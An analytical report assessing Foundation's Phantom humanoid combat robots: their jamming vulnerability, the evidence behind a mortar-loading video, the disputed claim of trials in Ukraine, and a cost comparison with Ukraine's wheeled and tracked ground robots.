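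AMD expected the X100 to be available in production quantities in the last quarter of 2026. It based its published performance figures on a similar existing chip, mostly running at 45 watts. That is a small share of the 500 to 750 watts that the MK-2's battery can supply on average. A robot used in war needs enough computing power on board because one that relies on a distant data centre loses that power when the connection fails.

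### What happens when jamming cuts the link

Jamming drowns a radio signal in noise, and its effect depends on where the jammer is. A jammer near the robot can block incoming commands while video still reaches the operator, who may see a danger but be unable to steer the robot away from it. A jammer near the operator can block the video while commands still get through. Thick walls can also weaken the signal in both directions. Robotics Press' *Phantom (Humanoid Combat Robot)*, an anonymous profile, identifies the need for a dependable link as a risk. Foundation's published specifications for the MK-1 do not cover what the robot does when it loses contact.

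The simplest response is to stop. A wheeled robot can switch off its motors and stay where it is, but a humanoid that did this while standing would collapse. It has to keep balancing, which uses the battery, or lower itself into a stable crouch. Either way, the robot may block a doorway that soldiers need, or the enemy may capture an expensive machine.

The Phantom could instead return the way it came, but it would need a map or a record of its route. It could not rely on satellite navigation, which works poorly indoors and which an enemy may be jamming, so it would have to recognise the route with its cameras. Smoke, darkness or a door that has since closed could prevent it from doing so.

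The robot could instead continue alone. Pathak told Koetsier that the robots would be "autonomous on how, but not on what", with people deciding where they go. A robot that already had its instructions could finish carrying a crate to the next building if nothing important changed on the way. If the stairs were blocked, nobody could give it new instructions. An armed robot might also have to decide whether to fire.

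Jamming also stops the operator from correcting the robot's mistakes. In the ten-step example, the robot completed the task 97.5 percent of the time when a person could catch each failure and have it try again. Without that person, and if the robot couldn't notice its own mistakes, the success rate would fall back to 60 percent.

Some drones in Ukraine avoid radio jamming by trailing a thin optical fibre that carries their video and commands. A humanoid could do the same across open ground, but inside a building the fibre could catch on a door or banister, or wrap around the robot's legs.

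## The May 2026 mortar video and other demonstrations

In May 2026, Foundation released footage of a Phantom loading a mortar, a short tube that fires shells at a high angle. Two months later, the robot failed to complete the same task during a visit.

### What is known about the video

Duncan writes that the robot in the video "moves gingerly". He does not say how long the footage is, whether Foundation sped it up, whether the round was live, or whether a person was operating the robot with a headset. ntv ran a picture titled, in German, "A Phantom MK-1 loads a mortar", and Focal News also identifies the robot as the MK-1.

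Loading a mortar involves no quick battlefield decision, because whoever aims the tube has already chosen the target. Duncan nonetheless presents the video alongside Pathak's vision of robots that make such decisions.

Pathak described a more limited programme to the BBC, whose report Hiru News republished in June 2026. He said the company's pilot with the US military covered handling weapons but not firing them. That distinction is less clear for a mortar, because many mortars fire as soon as the round slides to the bottom of the tube. Loading the round in the video was only handling a weapon if the round was a dummy, but could have meant firing it if the round was live.

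By November, according to InternetUA, Foundation's defence work was focused on logistics, though the company did not rule out building armed versions if the US military asked for them.

### What the task tests

To load the mortar, the robot has to find the round with its cameras and close its hand around it near the middle, so that the round doesn't tip. The MK-1 can't move its fingers separately, but that matters less for gripping a round than for pulling a trigger.

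Carrying the round is fairly easy on flat ground. If the 80 kg robot holds a 4 kg round 40 cm in front of its body, their combined centre of mass is about 2 cm further forward than the robot's alone (4 × 40 ÷ 84), which is small compared with the length of a foot.

Lining the round up with the tube is much harder. Roboticists call this problem "peg-in-hole" insertion, and small errors matter a lot. If the shoulder is off by one degree, a hand 60 cm away is off by about 1 cm. If a half-metre object tilts by one degree, its far end moves by nearly 9 mm. The robot has to detect such errors by sight or touch and correct them.

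The BBC reported that the MK-1 had "no proper wrists yet", but Foundation lists a wrist motor for it, so perhaps the wrist could turn the hand but not bend it. If so, the robot would have to tilt the mortar round with its elbow and shoulder, which would also move the hand, so it would have to correct the hand's position each time it adjusted the angle.

The hand then has to release the round cleanly. If a finger drags, the round can tilt when it is too late for the robot to catch it. Finally, the robot has to step back without tripping over the mortar.

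If the robot completed each of these five steps 95 percent of the time, it would load a single round 77 percent of the time and three in a row 46 percent of the time. A trained human loader takes a few seconds per round and rarely fails.

The task would be easier still if Foundation's staff put the round and the mortar in exactly the same places for every attempt, because the robot could then succeed by repeating a fixed series of movements, as factory robots have done for decades. In the field, a crew would have to put the ammunition wherever there was room.

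### What visitors saw

Focal News reported on 14 November 2026 that the MK-1 did not complete the mortar task in 15 minutes during a visit in July. A person can do the task in seconds. The one-line account does not identify the visitor or explain what went wrong. The robot may have dropped the round several times, or a software fault may have stopped it before it began.

The BBC visited Foundation between the video's release and the failed attempt. Its reporter expected something resembling combat but found the robot playing with coloured children's blocks. Pathak explained that the company needed data from the robot "just interacting with its environment" to train its world model. He also pushed the robot around the room to demonstrate its stability and showed how it walked. The reporter saw a training session, which is weak evidence about the mortar task, but it suggests that Foundation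 was still working on basic handling a month after it released the video.

Militarnyi's *Ukraine Receives Phantom MK-1 Humanoid Robots for Testing*, which draws on an article in Time magazine, reports that one Phantom fell several times with loud crashes during an earlier visit by Time's journalists. It also quotes Prahlad Vadakkepat, a robotics researcher at the National University of Singapore, who says a person falling next to a baby knows how to land without hurting it and asks whether a humanoid could do the same. The same concern applies to soldiers working beside a robot carrying ammunition.

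Militarnyi also published a photograph, supplied by Foundation, of LeBlanc with an MK-1. The caption places them at "a robot weapon test" but does not name the weapon or mention any shots. The article appeared before April 2026, yet in July Pathak still said weapons tests would begin the following year. Both accounts can be true if the earlier test only checked whether the robot could hold a gun, which Campbell saw it do in February.

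In September, Tangermann (2026) wrote in *These Robot Soldiers Are Getting Downright Terrifying* that the MK-1 did not appear ready to hold a gun or run into fire on its own any time soon. This does not contradict the photograph, since a person can put a gun in a robot's hand.

| Date | Who was watching | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Orrall, for CNET | The robot punched, walked and fell over; Orrall also operated it by headset |
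| By November 2025 | Newsweek staff, at their offices | A live demonstration showed "there is still a ways to go", in the magazine's words |
| February 2026 | Time's journalists | The robot held guns; one Phantom fell several times |
| May 2026 | Foundation, which released the footage | A Phantom loaded a mortar |
| June 2026 | The BBC | The robot handled blocks, walked and stayed upright when pushed |
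| July 2026 | A visitor Focal News does not identify | The robot failed to complete the mortar task in 15 minutes |

The only successful use of the mortar in this table comes from footage that Foundation chose to release. Pathak described a demonstration to Homeland Security officials, and eWeek's *Humanoid Robots at the US Border* (2026) also reported it, but it adds little evidence without the officials' own account of how well the robot performed.

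### How far the technology is behind expectations

Giuseppe Loianno, who runs the Agile Robotics and Perception Lab at the University of California, Berkeley, told Focal News that there was a gap between what the market expects and what the technology can provide. He put the gap at "a decade or even more" and rejected an estimate of two or three years.

Fankhauser, the robotics adviser, was slightly more optimistic. He told the BBC that things might be different in five or ten years.

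Neither estimate rules out Foundation's plan to test weapons in 2027. A robot could fire a rifle at a paper target next year and still be a decade away from searching a defended building. Loianno was speaking about the market's expectations in general, so his estimate is not a forecast for loading mortars, which is a far narrower problem.

Even the broader goal may take less than a decade, given the Phantom's new hands and the high success rates of other companies' robots on individual tasks. But Griffin, the humanoid researcher, told the BBC that the human form gives people "an impression of human-level capability" and that the systems inside still cannot handle open-ended uncertainty.

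### Whether the job needs a humanoid

Scott Patterson, who spent 11 years in the Marines and now runs a laundry robotics startup in San Francisco, watched the video and told Focal News, "You don't need a humanoid robot for that. You just make an auto turret."

He is probably right about this task. The tube stays in place, the rounds are all the same shape, and the loading movement hardly changes. A purpose-built machine works well under those conditions and does not need to balance or control fingers. Some vehicle-mounted mortars already load mechanically.

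Foundation responds that one humanoid robot can do many jobs with tools made for people. An army could keep its ordinary mortars and give the robot other work when it isn't firing them.

At a mortar position, someone also has to unload the ammunition from a truck, carry it over, unpack it and later help move the mortar. An automatic turret does none of this, and people still have to refill it. According to Militarnyi, Foundation also planned tests with the US Marine Corps in which the Phantom would learn to place explosives on doors, so that troops could enter buildings more safely. Like loading a mortar, this would require the robot to carry an object, position it accurately, let go and move away.

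But the footage Duncan describes shows the robot loading the mortar, the part of the work where a turret has the greatest advantage. A video of the robot fetching a crate from a truck, unpacking it and loading the mortar would support Foundation's argument much better.

A robot with many jobs can do only one at a time. If the Phantom is at the truck when the order to fire arrives, a soldier has to load the mortar or wait for the robot to walk back. The robot also saves little labour until it is reliable. If it fails at loading one time in four, a soldier has to stand by to take over and is still in danger.

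### How much a video can prove

If the footage is genuine, a Phantom loaded a mortar at least once, so its arms and hands could make the necessary movements. It is then unlikely that the July failure was due to a basic physical limit, such as an arm too short to reach the tube.

Footage of this kind can be fake. In May 2026, a news video on Dailymotion reported that viral clips of a Chinese robot army were fake, then presented the Phantom as a real machine in development. Nobody quoted in these reports suggests that Foundation faked its mortar footage.

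It is much harder to tell from a video who is controlling the robot, because a person with a headset could be standing just outside the picture. When Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, fell during a demonstration in late 2025, some viewers suspected a remote operator. Elon Musk insisted that recent demonstrations used "AI, not teleoperated" control, according to the newsletter Superhuman AI. If someone was operating the Phantom, the mortar video provides evidence about its joints and remote controls, but almost no evidence about what the robot has learned to do by itself.

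Viewers can also misjudge which tasks are difficult. Fortune (2025) reported that speakers at a December 2025 conference warned against being dazzled by acrobatics, since a robot that can do a backflip may struggle to climb stairs or pick up a glass of water. The mortar video could mislead people in a similar way, because the weapon makes the scene look advanced even though the robot would need much the same skills to put a bottle into a narrow rack.

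The most important missing information is the number of attempts. If the robot succeeds one time in five and Foundation filmed ten attempts, it would have an 89 percent chance of recording at least one success. A clip of that success could look the same as a clip of a robot that never fails.

The July visit matters because Foundation could not discard a failure that a visitor saw, as it could a failed take. A robot that succeeds one time in five fails 80 percent of single attempts, and one that succeeds nine times in ten fails 10 percent, so seeing one failure favours the lower success rate by eight to one. This evidence would be weaker if the Phantom had an unusual fault that day, or if Foundation had changed its software since May. It is also of little use for judging the MK-2, which has different hands and a new control system.

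Outside competitions can provide better evidence if the organisers choose the tasks and report the failures. The US Army has run one for humanoids, which Terrill (2026) covered in October in *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots*. The article's summary reads, "They're still a long way off from mass-producing Terminators."

Foundation could also publish an uncut recording of many consecutive attempts, with any operator in view and the ammunition in a different place each time. Twenty consecutive successes would indicate, with 95 percent confidence, that the robot fails less than about 14 percent of the time under those conditions. Foundation would need about 300 consecutive successes to show a failure rate below 1 percent.

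## Whether the Phantom was tested in Ukraine

Foundation says it tested the Phantom with the Ukrainian military in early 2026, though it probably did not. The company may have sent two robots to the border, or even across it, but the people best placed to know deny that anyone demonstrated them in Ukraine. A trial with the military would be stronger evidence than any video, because people outside the company would have watched the robot succeed or fail.

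### What Foundation told reporters

Before the trip, Foundation announced that it planned to send two unarmed robots to Ukraine by the end of the month for "military reconnaissance", according to an eWeek report that drew on the local television station NBC Bay Area.

In March 2026, Time magazine reported that two Phantoms "were sent to Ukraine" in February and were initially meant to support reconnaissance at the front. The article, reprinted in The Independent (Uganda) as *Rise of the AI soldiers* (2026), did not identify who received the robots or describe anything they did there.

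Campbell, the Time reporter, saw the Phantom at Foundation's headquarters, but he appears to have relied on the company for his account of events in Ukraine. Militarnyi and United24 Media's *Humanoid Robot Soldiers Have Arrived in Ukraine* made this clearer than Time did, by attributing the report of the delivery to what Foundation had told the magazine.

Campbell also wrote about what LeBlanc discovered "upon taking Phantom to Ukraine", a phrase that is the reporter's rather than LeBlanc's. In the remarks Time quotes, LeBlanc calls the conflict "a complete robot war" and compares it with Afghanistan, but he does not mention a place he visited or a task the robot performed. Elsewhere the article describes the front line as somewhere Foundation "wants to get Phantoms" so that it can learn from real use.

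On 3 April Semafor reported that tests in Ukraine had begun. Pathak told Semafor he wanted to "validate this year and scale next year", which suggests that he did not yet consider the robot proven.

By late May, according to The Next Web, he had told the business channel CNBC that the testing had proved the robots could collect supplies, a job that now exposes soldiers to danger. Ukrinform's *US start-up plans to send new humanoid military robots to Ukraine* relays the same CNBC report, which described a "pilot demonstration" backed by the US government and involving Ukrainian officials. If that is accurate, officials of both governments could confirm it.

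According to Humanoid.guide's summary of the BBC's June report, Foundation said the Ukrainian military was testing two Phantoms and that the testing included weaponisation. In March, Ukrainian News' *Ukraine receives Phantom MK-1 humanoid robots for testing at front* had reported that the robots would not hold weapons yet. Both reports could be right if the soldiers later practised handling weapons without firing them, which is how Pathak described the company's American pilot to the BBC. Or Foundation may have given different reporters different accounts.

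In July, Euronews and the Washington Post attributed the Ukraine claim to the company. When these reports identify a source for the trial, it is Pathak, LeBlanc or Foundation itself. The founders were in a position to know, but they were also trying to sell robots to armies, and a trial in a real war would have helped sales.

### The people who contradict it

On 14 November 2026, the San Francisco outlet Focal News published an account contradicting the claim that the Phantom was tested in Ukraine. The journalist Craig Smith, who had accompanied Foundation's team, said they never crossed the border. Brave1 confirmed that no demonstrations took place. LeBlanc had written in an email that he "didn't mean to suggest we'd actually delivered a demo".

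| Person or body | Account | What they could know |
|---|---|---|
| Pathak | The tests proved that the robots can collect supplies | What his staff told him, and more if he travelled with them |
| LeBlanc | Told Time about the war in Ukraine; later wrote that he had not meant to suggest a demonstration took place | What the company did, as its president at the time |
| Smith | The team never crossed the border | Where the team went while he was with it |
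| Brave1 | No demonstrations took place | Tests it arranged, and probably others it heard about |
| Ukraine's defence ministry | Declined to comment | Whether its forces received or used a Phantom |

LeBlanc's email is the most damaging evidence because it undercuts a claim that had helped his own company. He also wrote it before Foundation dismissed him on 25 November, so it cannot have been revenge for the dismissal. He and Pathak may already have been on bad terms because of their dispute over a company loan to Pathak, which Faisal reported in *Robot-Soldier Startup Foundation Erupts in Founder Lawsuit* (2026). But if LeBlanc had wanted to hurt Pathak, he would have had better ways to do it than admitting that his own remarks had misled people.

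The email also contradicts CNBC's report of a pilot demonstration, because LeBlanc says he never meant to claim that there was one.

Smith has less reason than either founder to favour one version. But his account covers the team's movements, and he could have missed a separate shipment or a later visit. Brave1 works with many of the companies that want to test equipment in Ukraine, and it has no obvious motive to hide a successful trial by an American one. A Ukrainian brigade could still have arranged a trial with Foundation without telling Brave1.

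All three denials appeared in one article with no named author. The relevant passage is two sentences long and does not specify which border the team reached or when. A longer account from Smith, with dates and places, would greatly strengthen the case that the Phantom was not tested in Ukraine.

### Ways both accounts could be partly true

The robots may have crossed the border as freight while the team stayed behind. Time's statement that Foundation sent two Phantoms to Ukraine and Smith's statement about the team would then both be correct. Brave1 and LeBlanc would also be right if nobody demonstrated the robots.

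Pathak's claims to CNBC do not fit this version. Somebody had to operate the robots while they collected supplies and stand them up whenever they fell. Ukrainian soldiers are unlikely to have run a successful logistics trial with two such machines and no help from the company's staff.

A simpler possibility is that the robots left San Francisco for Ukraine, but neither they nor the team entered the country. "Sent to Ukraine" would then describe where Foundation meant them to go. LeBlanc could have learned about the "robot war" from Ukrainians he met on the trip, some of whom may have been officials. Those meetings could have become "tests conducted with Ukrainian officials" as the founders retold the story. Pathak's statement about supply pickups would still be false, or true only of an exercise outside Ukraine.

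Foundation might also have run a later trial without Smith. The reports from May and June described testing as still under way, which would be odd if the only trip had ended in February. But those reports concern the same two robots the company said it had sent earlier in the year. Focal News also does not limit Brave1's denial to one trip, and LeBlanc would presumably have mentioned a later success when explaining away the earlier claim.

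The evidence therefore suggests a trip that ended without a demonstration in Ukraine. The robots may still have entered the country, but they more likely stayed with the team, since a startup with few working prototypes would have had little reason to send two into a war zone with nobody to run them.

Foundation could easily settle the matter. A customs record would show that the robots entered Ukraine. To prove they were tested there, the company could name the unit that used them, or release dated footage from a recognisable place in the country with a soldier willing to vouch for it.

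### How the robots reached the front line in the headlines

Time reported the robots' destination and purpose, and other outlets soon described that purpose as something the robots were already doing. On 13 March, Levytska (2026), in *Two humanoid soldier robots delivered to Ukraine by US company*, wrote that Foundation had "handed over" the robots to Ukraine. Censor.NET's *Two Phantom humanoid robots "serve" in AFU* described them as serving in the Ukrainian armed forces and carrying out missions on the front line. It credited Time, which had reported neither, and the text under its headline described the reconnaissance missions as still to come.

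Defense Mirror's *American Humanoid Robots to Battle Russian Soldiers on Ukrainian Frontline* gave the robots a combat role. It also changed LeBlanc's "complete robot war" to "a full-scale war of robots", and turned the 300 combat missions that Time credited him with into combat flights by a Marine pilot. Changes like these usually come from translating an article into another language and then back.

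Barrientos's *Robot Soldiers Hit the Battlefield in Ukraine* also switched to the present tense, describing the Phantoms as "currently operating in Ukrainian combat zones". The Defense Post's *A New Kind of Warfighter Enters the Battlefield* reported that the robots had gone to Kyiv to support frontline forces.

Ukrinform, Ukraine's state news agency, cited Time for the delivery in *Ukraine receives humanoid robots for testing in combat conditions*, so its article is not independent confirmation that the robots had arrived. The agency also misread Time's report. Time had reported that Foundation was preparing Phantoms for possible combat use by the Pentagon, but Ukrinform wrote that the Pentagon was preparing them.

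CNBC's interview prompted a second round of coverage in late May. Kravchenko's *CNBC: Startup linked to Trump's son tests humanoid combat robots in Ukraine* describes cargo deliveries in the text, despite the combat robots in its headline. The Public's *Ukraine is already testing humanoid robots on the front line* describes "demonstration trials" in the article itself. prm.ua's *Ukraine tested humanoid robots on the front* (2026) attributes the testing to Ukraine.

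Four days later, RBC-Ukraine's *Robots in real war* (2026) called the tests successful. It cited Militarnyi, which had cited CNBC, which had interviewed Pathak. A reader would have had to follow the citations back to CNBC to learn that this verdict came from Pathak, who was selling the robot.

The claim also appears in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's public monitor of AI incidents, where an AI system writes summaries from news articles. OECD's *Deployment of AI-Powered Humanoid Soldier Robots in Ukraine* (2026) recorded in March that Foundation had delivered the robots for frontline testing. By 30 May, according to OECD's *Autonomous Humanoid Combat Robots Tested in Ukraine by US Startup* (2026), they were "currently performing logistics tasks" in the war zone. Neither summary attributes the claim to the company. According to the monitor's disclaimer, its entries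 do not represent the organisation's official views.

Something similar happened to the July interview within a day. Euronews reported that humanoids might become weapons by 2027. That evening, Stenlund (2026) reported in Swedish, in *Humanoida krigsrobotar testas i Ukraina*, that a chief executive had predicted humanoids could be on the battlefield "on a larger scale" as early as the following year, which implies that some were already there. ntv headlined its German article "Test with Ukrainian military".

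The claim continued to appear after the denials. On 17 November, three days after Focal News published them, Wilkins wrote that Foundation had sent two robots to the front lines, where they "reportedly performed reconnaissance duties".

These articles repeat two or three conversations with the same company, so they provide little independent evidence. A remark by Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, is more informative. *Ukraine's former defense minister launches 'Manhattan Project' for killer robots* (Livingstone, 2026) reported on 30 September that he wanted humanoid-like robots on the battlefield within six months. That would be a strange goal if two were already serving there, but it does not rule out a small trial away from the fighting.

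### Whether the redesign needed a trial in Ukraine

Foundation has attributed improvements in the MK-2 to the trial. This would be indirect evidence that the company went to Ukraine if it had learned things it could only have learned there. Foundation says the MK-1 carried too little, could not work in wet conditions and ran down its battery too soon. Militarnyi presented these limits as findings of the Ukrainian tests.

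The payload limit was public months before the trip. NewsNation's *AI-powered soldiers* gave the 20 kg figure, and OODA Loop's *AI-powered soldiers*, a brief on that report, appeared on 23 October 2025. The other problems were also visible from San Francisco:

| Problem with the MK-1 | Evidence from outside Ukraine |
|---|---|
| Cannot work in the wet | Time listed waterproofing in March 2026 as an upgrade due in April |
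| Runs out of power too soon | Time listed larger battery packs as due in April |
| Falls over | Visitors saw falls in 2025 and February 2026 |
| Cannot move its fingers separately | Pathak told Koetsier in November 2025 |

The dates in Time's article are especially hard to reconcile with the company's explanation. By mid-March, Foundation had settled on waterproofing, bigger batteries, a payload of 175 pounds (79 kg), cast bodywork and electronics rearranged to make short circuits less likely, and it expected the new robot to be ready in April. The trip to Ukraine was in February, which would have left only a few weeks to hold the trial, study the results and redesign most of the machine. Foundation had almost certainly begun the redesign before the robots went to Ukraine.

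The MK-2 then ran late, and Foundation did not unveil it until November, which gave the company another seven months to apply anything it learned. Over that period, the claimed payload rose from 175 to 200 pounds. By June, according to BBC's *Could humanoid robots be heading for the battlefield?*, the plans also covered fall recovery and new wrists. A trial could have prompted some of these changes, but so could a few weeks of laboratory work in which the MK-1 struggled with blocks and fell over.

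A real trial near the front would probably have taught Foundation something less predictable. Time reports that Russian jamming makes remote control unreliable in Ukraine, and the Phantom needed an operator whenever its learned skills failed. An engineer back from such a trial might be expected to mention lost connections first, but none of the upgrades Time listed deals with jamming.

LeBlanc did bring back some ideas about how armies might use the robot. He told Time that soldiers at the front stay dug in and are exposed to drones whenever they leave cover, so a humanoid could carry supplies to them or scout low bunkers that drones cannot enter. He also thought its heat signature might pass for a person's and confuse enemy surveillance. These ideas are reasonable, but he could have got them by talking to Ukrainian soldiers inside or outside Ukraine. Testing the last one would take little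 more than comparing a Phantom with a person on a thermal camera.

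## Humanoids against the wheeled and tracked robots already in use

Ground robots in Ukraine already routinely carry supplies to soldiers dug in at the front, one of the jobs LeBlanc suggested for the Phantom. These uncrewed vehicles run on wheels or tracks, and most are little more than a motorised cargo bed with cameras and a radio. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported in July, in *Machines instead of people* (2026), that they had carried out 66,300 missions since the start of the year. By the end of November the total was 203,019, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast* (2026).

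### Who counts the missions

The July total covers January to June. The ministry's *Robots at work* (2026) lists missions by month, and the first six months add up to 66,294. Monthly missions rose from 7,511 in January to 25,143 in August, and UNITED24 Media reports 31,769 for November.

A mission in these figures appears to mean one completed supply or evacuation run. According to the ministry's *Over 9,000 frontline missions in March* (2026), a unit plans the run in DELTA, Ukraine's battlefield management system, and reports the result there. Specialists at Brave1 verify the result, and the unit earns points that it can exchange for drones and more ground robots in an online marketplace. This gives units a reason to report every run, and perhaps to make two trips where one would do. Brave1's checks should catch invented runs, although Brave1 also promotes the technology and benefits from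 high numbers.

The count leaves out failures. A Ukrainian officer quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* said that in some conditions Russian drones and rough ground stop the robots from reaching their destination four times out of five. The totals are good evidence that ground robots do a lot of work, but they don't measure how many robots Ukraine loses doing it.

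Most of the growth in ground-robot missions in early 2026 came from more units taking part. According to Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook*, the number of units using ground robots rose from 117 in January to 230 in May. That works out at 64 missions per unit in January and 61 in May. Missions had also risen from 2,931 in November 2025 to 5,251 in December, according to Kabachynskyi's *Ukraine’s Robot Army Is Now Running 7,000 Missions a Month* (2026), but better record-keeping may explain some of that increase. ArmyInform's *DELTA expands* (2026) reports that 82 units joined the new reporting scheme in two weeks of December, and some of them had probably been using robots before that.

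Ukraine's General Staff credits ground robots with reducing casualties by up to 30 percent, according to Euromaidan Press, which is a very large effect if accurate. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in April 2026 that robots had saved lives more than 22,000 times in three months. That figure is too high because it counts each of 22,000 missions as a life saved, and many soldiers would have survived the same trip.

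### What the robots do

The ministry's *Over 22,000 UGVs contracted since the start of 2026* (2026) describes the overwhelming majority of the ground robots it ordered as logistics machines, followed by engineering and then combat models. The logistics robots carry ammunition, food and water to the front and often bring wounded soldiers back. The Lowy Institute reports that the 3rd Assault Brigade moved more than 200 tonnes this way in a month. At the ministry's figure of 200 to 300 kg per load, that would take about 670 to 1,000 runs.

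Engineering robots lay and clear mines. Some robots are themselves weapons. In January 2026, the 3rd Assault Brigade released footage of one that carried 12 anti-tank mines to a building sheltering Russian soldiers. Others have a machine gun or grenade launcher on a remotely operated turret. These get most of the attention, but Roman Tkachenko of Tencore, a Ukrainian manufacturer that has delivered more than 4,000 ground robots, told Janes (2026) that only "a very small number" were in combat roles.

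The best-known combat robot belonged to the 3rd Assault Brigade. It weighed 500 to 600 kg, carried a heavy machine gun and held a section of the front by itself for 45 days, according to Kyiv Post, which cited Militarnyi and confirmed the story with the unit's commander. The robot still needed people, because an electric vehicle cannot run for 45 days on one charge. Either it went back for power and ammunition or somebody brought them. The account comes from the brigade itself and describes only one robot in one place, but it is believable, because a machine gun covering a fixed stretch of ground can deter an attack without moving much.

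Soldiers have also surrendered to ground robots. The Lowy Institute describes three Russians who surrendered to one near Lyman in January 2026, probably the first recorded case. Fedorov said that more than 100 Russians surrendered over the winter thanks to uncrewed systems, a figure that includes surrenders involving flying drones.

A larger claim is more doubtful. Zelensky said in April that ground robots and drones had taken a Russian position without any infantry, and that the occupiers surrendered. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* notes that he did not identify the operation, and the closest match it found was an attack north of Kharkiv in December 2025. The Wall Street Journal, which had covered that attack after watching Ukrainian footage, reported no surrenders, and a spokesperson for the brigade said its soldiers found Russian bodies when they went in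 to secure the position. If Zelensky meant this attack, people still had to occupy the ground after robots won the fight.

### How operators control them

Livingstone reports that the ground robots in use almost always have a human operator, who usually drives them over Starlink, the satellite internet service. Robot Today's *Future warfare* reports that the operator can be as far as 10 kilometres away, watching video from the robot's cameras. Some armed models have software that helps the operator spot people at longer range.

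American bomb-disposal teams have long struggled with depth perception when they steer robots by video over broken ground, according to the Modern War Institute's *Networked for war*. On a flat screen, a shallow rut can look much like a ditch that will tip the robot over.

The radio connection is also a weakness, because hills, trees and buildings block signals more near the ground than in the air. Crews keep backup radios and sometimes fly a drone overhead to relay the signal.

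### A tracked robot and a humanoid side by side

Tencore's Termit is a fair example of a Ukrainian cargo robot. Its specifications in the table below come from NV (2025). The Phantom figures are Foundation's own for the MK-2, except the speed, which is the MK-1's, and the price, which is a round number assumed for comparison.

| | Termit | Phantom MK-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | About $13,000 | $100,000 (assumed) |
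| Payload | Up to 300 kg | About 90 kg, held close to the body |
| Running time | 12 hours | 4–6 hours |
| Top speed | 10 km/h | 6 km/h |
| Height | 1.2 m | 1.83 m |
| Width | 1.2 m, too wide for most doorways | Roughly that of a person |

The Termit's price is typical. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine is first country to fund combat humanoid robots* reports that Ukrainian forces received 1,028 ground robots worth 487 million hryvnias through one state marketplace, an average of about $11,400 each. Equipment adds to the cost. Flash Army, an online shop, sells a later version of the Termit with Starlink for 688,973 hryvnias, or about $16,600 at the same exchange rate.

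The difference in running time may matter more than it appears from the table. A Ukrainian soldier cited by the Lowy Institute said his unit used one Termit for 18 runs in a month, totaling 88.5 hours on the move. That is almost five hours per run, so an MK-2 on the same job could run out of power on the way back, even if it runs for as long as Foundation estimates.

The Termit's lower height is a less clear-cut advantage. It can hide behind a low wall that a standing Phantom would show above, but from directly above, as a drone often sees its target, the Termit is bigger, covering about 1.8 square metres of ground. The stronger argument for tracks is that a humanoid falls over if a near miss breaks its knee, while a tracked vehicle with a broken camera stays upright.

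Wheeled and tracked robots are also easier to repair. Euromaidan Press (2026) describes the Vepr, a Ukrainian model that carries about 350 kg and has two electric motors, compared with about 20 in the Phantom MK-1. War on the Rocks explains that units need vehicles they can fix near the front with standard parts and replace quickly when repair isn't possible.

### What the price of one humanoid buys

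Suppose an army has $100,000 to spend on moving supplies. It can buy one humanoid at the assumed price, or about six ground robots at $17,000 each, the middle of the range that Robot Today gives for a cargo model. Assume that each ground robot carries 200 kg per trip and the humanoid carries 90 kg, and that on every trip either the machine delivers its load and returns or the army loses both.

Robot Today estimates that a cargo robot lasts seven or eight trips before it is hit or breaks down. The site gives no source, but the estimate is compatible with Ukraine's orders. At that rate, November's missions would have used up more than 4,000 robots, and the ministry was ordering between 3,000 and 4,000 a month in the first half of the year.

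A machine with a one in eight chance of being lost on each trip makes eight trips on average. The last one fails, so it delivers seven loads. The table shows the results for other assumed loss rates.

| Share lost per trip (assumed) | Average deliveries per machine | Total from six ground robots | Total from one humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 22,800 kg | 1,710 kg |
| 12.5% | 7 | 8,400 kg | 630 kg |
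| 25% | 3 | 3,600 kg | 270 kg |
| 50% | 1 | 1,200 kg | 90 kg |

The ground robots deliver about 13 times as much at every loss rate, because the rate affects both options equally. To match ground robots that are lost on one trip in eight, the humanoid would have to be lost on only about one trip in 94 or cost about $7,500.

Buying six ground robots instead of one humanoid also spreads the risk. If each machine has a one in eight chance of being lost on a trip, that is also the chance that an army with one humanoid has nothing left after the first trip. The chance of losing all six ground robots on their first trips is about four in a million, if the losses are independent.

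The six ground robots need more operator time because they make 42 successful trips while the humanoid makes seven. But each of their trips moves more than twice as much, so they still deliver more per hour of operator time.

This comparison measures only the kilograms delivered to places a vehicle can reach. It doesn't count a humanoid's ability to carry a box from there down cellar steps.

### The case for legs and hands

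A ground robot can bring ammunition to within a few metres of a dugout, but somebody has to come out to unload it or to lift a wounded soldier onto it. Both tasks are dangerous because a Russian drone that has followed the robot may be waiting for a person to appear. A humanoid could in principle do the lifting, open doors and climb stairs. The Lowy Institute lists clearing trenches and buildings among the jobs for which Ukraine still needs soldiers.

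The two kinds of robot could also work together. A Termit could carry an 88 kg Phantom and more than 200 kg of supplies, which would save the humanoid's battery for the last 20 metres.

Cheaper robots, however, offer some of these advantages. A four-legged robot can climb stairs and is harder to knock over than a humanoid, and Ukraine already uses some. A tracked vehicle can carry a mechanical arm. The humanoid is the better choice only when a job needs both legs and two hands, such as carrying a casualty up from a basement.

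Armies can also change their own positions to suit vehicles. Tonya Levchuk of the Liberty Ukraine Foundation told the Lowy Institute that trenches will have to become wider and smoother so that ground robots can use them. Such changes don't help robots attack a building that the enemy holds, and this kind of attack remains the best argument for the human shape. But remote control works worst indoors, because a Starlink terminal needs a clear view of the sky, so a humanoid would have to do more by itself in the places where it is most useful.

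The US Army has announced a competition for humanoid prototypes, with up to $490,000 in prizes and $1.25 million in possible follow-on awards (Hepburn, 2025, *xTechHumanoid competition militarizes humanoid technology for Soldiers*).

### Brave1's grants for combat humanoids

Ukraine followed in July 2026, when Brave1 and the defence ministry announced a grant competition for humanoids built in Ukraine. Fedorov, then defence minister, wanted technology to do as much of the work of holding the front line as possible, according to *Ukraine to fund development of humanoid robots*. Andrii Hrytseniuk, the head of Brave1, said the first robots would be simple and later ones more complex. dev.ua's *Brave1 launches a grant competition for the development of humanoid robots* adds that the programme is only for military uses.

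The ministry is offering little money for humanoids. In *Brave1 launches new grants for defense technology projects*, it promises more than 100 million hryvnias (about $2.4 million) for humanoids, laser air defence, radars, aerial buggies and ways to stop glide bombs. An equal split would give humanoids about $480,000, less than a twentieth of what Foundation raised in its first funding round. Brave1's ordinary grants go up to 8 million hryvnias (about $190,000) per project, which could pay for a prototype but hardly for a machine ready for the front.

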